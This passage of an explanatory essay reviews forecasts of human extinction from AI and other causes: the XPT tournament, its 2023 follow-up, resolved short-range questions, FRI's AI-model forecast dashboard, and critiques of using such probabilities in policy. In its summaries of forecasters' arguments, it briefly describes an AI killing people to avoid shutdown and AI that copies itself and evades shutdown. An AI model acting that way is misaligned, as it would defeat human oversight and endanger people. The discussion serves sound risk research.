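The first two rows cover all the experts, but the AI and nuclear rows cover only specialists in those subjects, so the expert figure for nuclear war comes from about ten people.

The last row rules out one simple explanation, that experts exaggerate every danger. The two groups agree on the risks that can be estimated from a long record of impacts and eruptions, but the specialists are far more worried about the risks that have no such record. In percentage points, the gap over AI extinction is more than five times the gap over nuclear extinction. As a ratio, the disagreement over AI is not unusual, at about eight to one compared with seven to one for nuclear extinction.

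Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, yet they thought AI about five times more likely to cause extinction. Dividing the medians, which gives only a rough guide, suggests they expected about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in six AI catastrophes. The AI experts' medians suggest one in four for AI. The two groups were therefore fairly close on whether an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and mostly disagreed about whether one would happen.

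The gap also depends heavily on the date. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives median probabilities of AI extinction by 2030 of 0.02% for experts and 0.0001% for superforecasters, a ratio of 200 to one. For 2050, the medians are 1.1% and 0.03%, or about 37 to one, and for 2100 the ratio is eight to one.

FRI asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that discussing them could spread dangerous information. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, well below their figure for nuclear war. Ord had ranked engineered pathogens above nuclear war, and his broader definition alone would hardly explain the difference in order.

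The groups were much closer on the progress of AI. The median expert expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. They disagreed more about its effects. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. A superforecaster could therefore expect very capable AI and still think that regulation and slow adoption would keep its effects gradual.

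They also agreed surprisingly closely on how to divide resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that superforecasters put nuclear war first for the $50 billion in the later survey. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even if nuclear war deserved more in total.

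### Why four months of argument changed so little

The experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the private stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, even though the superforecasters moved away from the experts. The experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on the change and thinks growing public attention to AI safety may have reassured some experts. Dropouts also complicate the comparison, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

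In the teams' written rationales, sceptics stressed the logistical difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. They argued that two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, and that an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. Armies would fight back while it was still trying to gain control of mines and factories. Sceptics also argued that AI could strengthen defences as well as attacks, and that people had been wrongly predicting human-level AI for decades.

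The worried side answered that an AI could kill everyone without hunting people down. One team imagined a system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would kill remote tribes too. An AI might also attack people to stop them from shutting it down. Governments and companies might give it control of critical systems because it ran them much more efficiently. A single careless developer could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

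The logistical argument is good against extinction but much weaker against the death of a tenth of humanity, and the medians were already far apart on the probability of that. Even if everyone had accepted the sceptics' argument, most of the disagreement would have remained.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Ideal reasoners who pooled their evidence for four months should have moved closer together, but real people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

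The first of these findings could arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI will develop much as others expect until 2030, and become dangerous only later, would produce the same pattern. The second is better evidence of bias, because misjudging other people's forecasts is a mistake whoever is right about AI. Both findings concern the people worried about AI, though, and the sceptics were just as hard to persuade.

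Participants who commented on FRI's announcement had more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited over a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. That participant's team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and many of their notes looked hastily written. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject and had wanted to set up calls. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Karger, who read the arguments as they happened, found some excellent and others childish. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite Ord's figures, a superforecaster would reply that these were just one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion would end.

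The sample may have made agreement harder still. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world were unusually open to strange ideas. FRI did not measure personality, so this is a guess, but the experts were clearly not representative of their professions.

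Some readers have taken the reciprocal scores as a reason to trust the lower estimates, because in both groups the people who predicted others' forecasts well tended to give lower risks. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median risk of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100. The best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts.

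A more serious objection is that superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar notes, superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may reflect familiarity rather than insight into the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they were no more accurate than experts overall on the tournament's short-range questions. And if worried people overestimate how worried others are, that alone will give them bad scores. The link between good scores and low estimates may then just restate the 2025 paper's finding and provide no additional evidence about who is right about AI.

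### The 2023 follow-up

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants may never have encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, working with a smaller group in April and May 2023 and focusing only on AI risk.

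The project brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were seriously concerned about AI. The wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the two sides read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

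The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but not necessarily because of the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

Rosenberg's team also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the sides together. For each candidate, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about AI risk if it did or didn't happen. Take someone who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance, and that it would lower her estimate to 6.2%, while its absence would raise it to 29.7%. Her answers are consistent, because

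0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

At least half of each group had a question about as informative to them as this one.

Few of these questions did much to reduce the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg's team expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%, although it would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress, which dominate public debate, hardly mattered to either side.

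The 5% is less discouraging than it sounds. A consistent forecaster's present estimate is the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If two such forecasters also agree on how likely an event is, the gap between their estimates after they learn whether it happened must, on average, equal the gap today. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues in its summary of the project that if one question could be expected to settle most of the dispute, the two sides would already disagree less. Several answers supporting the same side might still change people's estimates a lot, and nobody knows how well people predict their own changes of mind.

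The groups' forecasts were more alike over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being as well as extinction. FRI had both widened the range of outcomes and extended the deadline, so the near agreement can't all be attributed to timing. Timing clearly mattered, though, since the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

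Rosenberg and his co-authors trace part of the dispute to general views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed to how humans drove large mammals extinct on most continents and were readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader of FRI's summary replied that the subject itself might explain this difference, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is strong evidence against the concerned participants' argument.

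That second reply has some force, but it assumes that the sceptics knew the argument in its strongest form. They could summarise most of their opponents' case well, but they left out the first claim in the concerned group's own summary, that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. The omission matters because, on that view, the optimists' forecast is the one that depends on a long chain of steps.

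Not everyone who gave a low estimate was relaxed about the risk. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance were both "too damn high" and should prompt the same policy response.

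## Checking the estimates, and the case against relying on them

Nobody will ever score a forecast of human extinction, but the people who made such forecasts in the XPT also answered short-range questions. The outcomes of 38 of these were known by mid-2025, and FRI published the scores in September 2025. These scores are the only direct test so far of the forecasters behind the tournament's figures.

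### The questions that have resolved

Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on the standard test sets MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Another asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had given to what happened.

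| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Each result favours the experts' view by between two and four to one. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to one, but that would be right only if the results were independent, and they aren't, because all four reflect the same rapid improvement in AI.

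Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with predictions of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI. The AI experts' greater accuracy may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject.

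Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

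These rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Their success is no reason to worry less about extinction. A rule that always predicts no change puts the probability of extinction at zero, and it would be correct every time until extinction happened.

FRI also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the accuracy scores give no reason to prefer the worried side or the sceptical one. With only 38 questions, luck makes up a good part of each person's score and could hide a weak correlation. Even a strong correlation would matter only if skill at three-year questions carries over to eighty-year ones.

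More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Would faster AI progress close the gap?

If superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction only because they expected AI to develop slowly, their estimates should move close to the experts' when they assume it develops quickly. FRI asked about this in its post-tournament survey of 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. Hadshar gives the medians.

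| Probability of extinction | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if AI is "transformative" by 2070 | 3% | 1% | 3 |
| By 2200, if AI is "transformative" by 2070 | 5% | 3% | 1.7 |

The estimates without any assumption are lower than the tournament's headline medians because they include only people who answered the later survey. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world just as profoundly. AI counted as transformative if world output in some year was more than 15% above its previous peak.

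Different expectations about the speed of AI progress therefore seem to explain part of the disagreement. When both groups assume AGI by 2070, the experts' figure for 2100 is still six times the superforecasters'. The gap shrinks more when the deadline moves to 2200, much as it did over longer periods in the 2023 follow-up.

The comparison has a problem, however, because the questions that assumed advanced AI asked for the probability of "human extinction" without saying that AI had to be the cause. The answers for AGI and 2100, 1% and 6%, are the same as the two groups' tournament medians for extinction from any cause, so some people may have repeated their general estimate.

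The superforecasters' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median date for advanced AI was 2060, which implies a better than even chance of its arrival by 2070. If AGI brings a 1% risk of extinction by AI, their overall estimate of that risk should be at least 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% they gave. Different definitions of advanced AI could account for some of this, but the fourfold rise from 0.225% to 1% is less reliable than it looks.

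### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts that AI models produce without human forecasters. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). FRI uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, with no more than one from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

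The Forecasting Research Institute published these medians for a global catastrophe, as they stood on 10 September 2026.

| Cause | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any cause | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The 6% for AI by 2050 is three times what LEAP's experts gave a few months earlier. The 12.3% for 2100 almost exactly matches the AI experts' figure in the XPT, but the match is hardly independent support, because models that search the web can find the XPT's results.

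For 2050 the four models ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so a change in one model's answer can move it noticeably. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026) soon reported a different AIRO estimate for AI by 2050, less than 5%, with the figure for all causes still at 8.5%. Because AIRO's estimates change, a quoted figure is hard to interpret without its date.

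The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) consults AI models mainly because of their record on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. According to FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems had matched superforecasters by July 2026. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but FRI also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

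Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now also equal or beat the best humans in the Metaculus Cup, another forecasting contest, so the case for parity does not depend on ForecastBench alone. He is more interested in how far this success extends beyond ordinary questions. The leading systems are specialised for forecasting, and he puts general-purpose models like those in AIRO about six months behind them.

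Conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens, are harder for AI. About a year before Alexander wrote, FRI found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. AIRO uses such questions to study how AI progress affects risk. In September, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high on the condition that AI abilities reach the upper quarter of each model's forecast range by March 2027.

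Even an accurate conditional forecast would not show that greater AI ability causes the extra danger, because an arms race might both speed up AI and make governments careless with it. To study the difference between correlation and causation, FRI has turned to Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what that change causes. They can then compare the results with the AI's predictions.

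Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly, and a forecast of catastrophe from AI depends heavily on how fast the field moves. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI did solve one. Alexander says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the field every year.

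### No reference class, theory or track record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using any of these numbers in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster needs past cases, a theory or a proven record to convince a sceptic, and that none of these exists for extinction by AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but these are little help in estimating how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A good theory can make up for missing cases, but there is no model for AI comparable to the one for asteroid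 impacts. Although nobody has observed an impact large enough to end civilisation, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests.

Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the XPT, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 12% or higher, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found the same kind of speculation anyone might offer.

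Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record would not settle the matter either, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability. The other otherwise does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and the penalty on each of those is tiny. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

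Those enormous numbers depend on assuming that the two people forecast different events, which adds a lot of noise. If they answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the floor applied, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Roughly 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1%. The cautious forecaster would have expected ten of those events to happen, and about five would. A test made up entirely of unlikely events could therefore expose a habit of exaggeration with about a thousand questions. It would not show whether someone who is good at judging rare floods and coups is also good at judging extinction.

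Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also think that scoring rules lead uncertain forecasters to give higher estimates. A forecaster equally torn between one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million gets her best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.34%, even though her middle guess is 0.01%. This last argument is weak, because the average is the correct probability for her and the one she should use in a decision.

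The suspicion about who takes part is more reasonable, but the 2025 scores complicate it. Narayanan and Kapoor advised anyone who trusts the XPT at all to prefer the superforecasters, because past research had found that they outperform specialists. On the questions that have resolved, superforecasters did no better than specialists overall and underestimated AI progress by more. This doesn't show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction, but it is a reason to doubt that forecasters always overestimate the danger.

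Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities for unique events. They object to governments basing policy on them, because governments owe the public a justification when they restrict its freedom, for instance by limiting the release of AI models that anyone can download and modify. They would instead forecast AI's effects on jobs or military spending, and choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't know that restricting AI is likely to increase it, as they claim. The reader added that good policies should also help if the risk is high.

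Another reader raised a difficulty that affects both sceptical and worried estimates. We can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people have to build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making a product that sells. A low estimate may already assume that safety work will be done, even when someone cites it to argue against that work.

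### How people make and cite the estimates

Some of the weaknesses come more from poor practice than from the subject. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) concluded that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard and rated the methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and value for policy. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Individual opinion scored very low on handling of uncertainty but high on ease of use, which probably explains its popularity.

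Calculating an estimate doesn't guarantee its quality either. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic, multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and his co-authors complain that researchers often cite poorly made estimates when better ones exist. Several sources cite an unpublished 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani that nobody can now find online. Misdescriptions are also common, even in careful reviews. Beard and his co-authors list Rees among those who estimated the probability of human extinction, although his even odds were about the survival of present civilisation.

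Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that a probability has to be tied to the severity of the event. He also argued that better analysis needs a lot of money, that rigorous methods are harder to use, and that analysts should design their work to support decisions. In response, Beard and his co-authors accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought the field could easily improve on both.

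One recommended remedy is the Delphi technique, in which experts give estimates in several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The XPT did something similar on a large scale, but its two groups' estimates for AI still differed widely at the end. Another approach gives more weight to the estimates of people who do well on test questions. Weighting by FRI's 2025 scores would probably change the estimates very little, because accuracy was unrelated to views on long-run risk.

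### Whether the numbers help

Harford's objection would apply even to an accurate forecast. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They did not ask what kind of machines would supply it, and their customers turned to laptops and games consoles. He suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures may likewise be a poor way to start a conversation about how to regulate AI or prevent particular harms. He also worries that talk of AI doom distracts from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

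People also interpret the same figure very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who, as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which politicians then turn back into vague fears.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger defends the estimates by arguing that decision-makers rely on forecasts whether they state them or not. Politicians who hold hearings on extinction by AI have already assumed that the risk is large enough to matter. Suppose a $10 billion programme would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion. In a simple cost-benefit analysis, the programme is worth paying for if the chance of the catastrophe is above 0.01%, so a government that rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the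 chance is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that this reasoning is dangerous, because with stakes so high, even a baseless estimate of 1% can justify drastic measures.

A stated number at least gives critics a specific claim to challenge. Because Ord put a number on the risk from climate change, Thorstad could ask what supported it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people see whose predictions about AI progress keep coming true, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and qualitative analysis. Numbers can also help with Harford's worry about neglected dangers. The XPT's superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, which we know only because they were asked for numbers.

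Karger claims little more than this. He compares the XPT to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, which give everyone a common starting point even when the forecasts are wrong. He concedes that nobody yet knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that policymakers find a number from an anonymous crowd harder to use than an analyst's explanation.

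In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet tried to rank threats to health this century with little use of such probabilities. Its list of 17, described in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026), puts malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons, and nuclear war followed by famine in a separate category because they could cause extinction. The commission chose the other 15 by how much ill health and early death governments could prevent by 2100, and obesity ranked highest. It left out mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, because nobody has made any and it is too early to quantify the danger.

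The commission's co-chair, Natalia Kanem, called the risk of extinction this century "non-zero". The commission's report includes figures for AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from specialists, but Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traces both to the 2022 XPT. The commission made no new estimate. The risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes is also above zero, but the commission left them off its list because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100, which is a judgement about probability even without a number.
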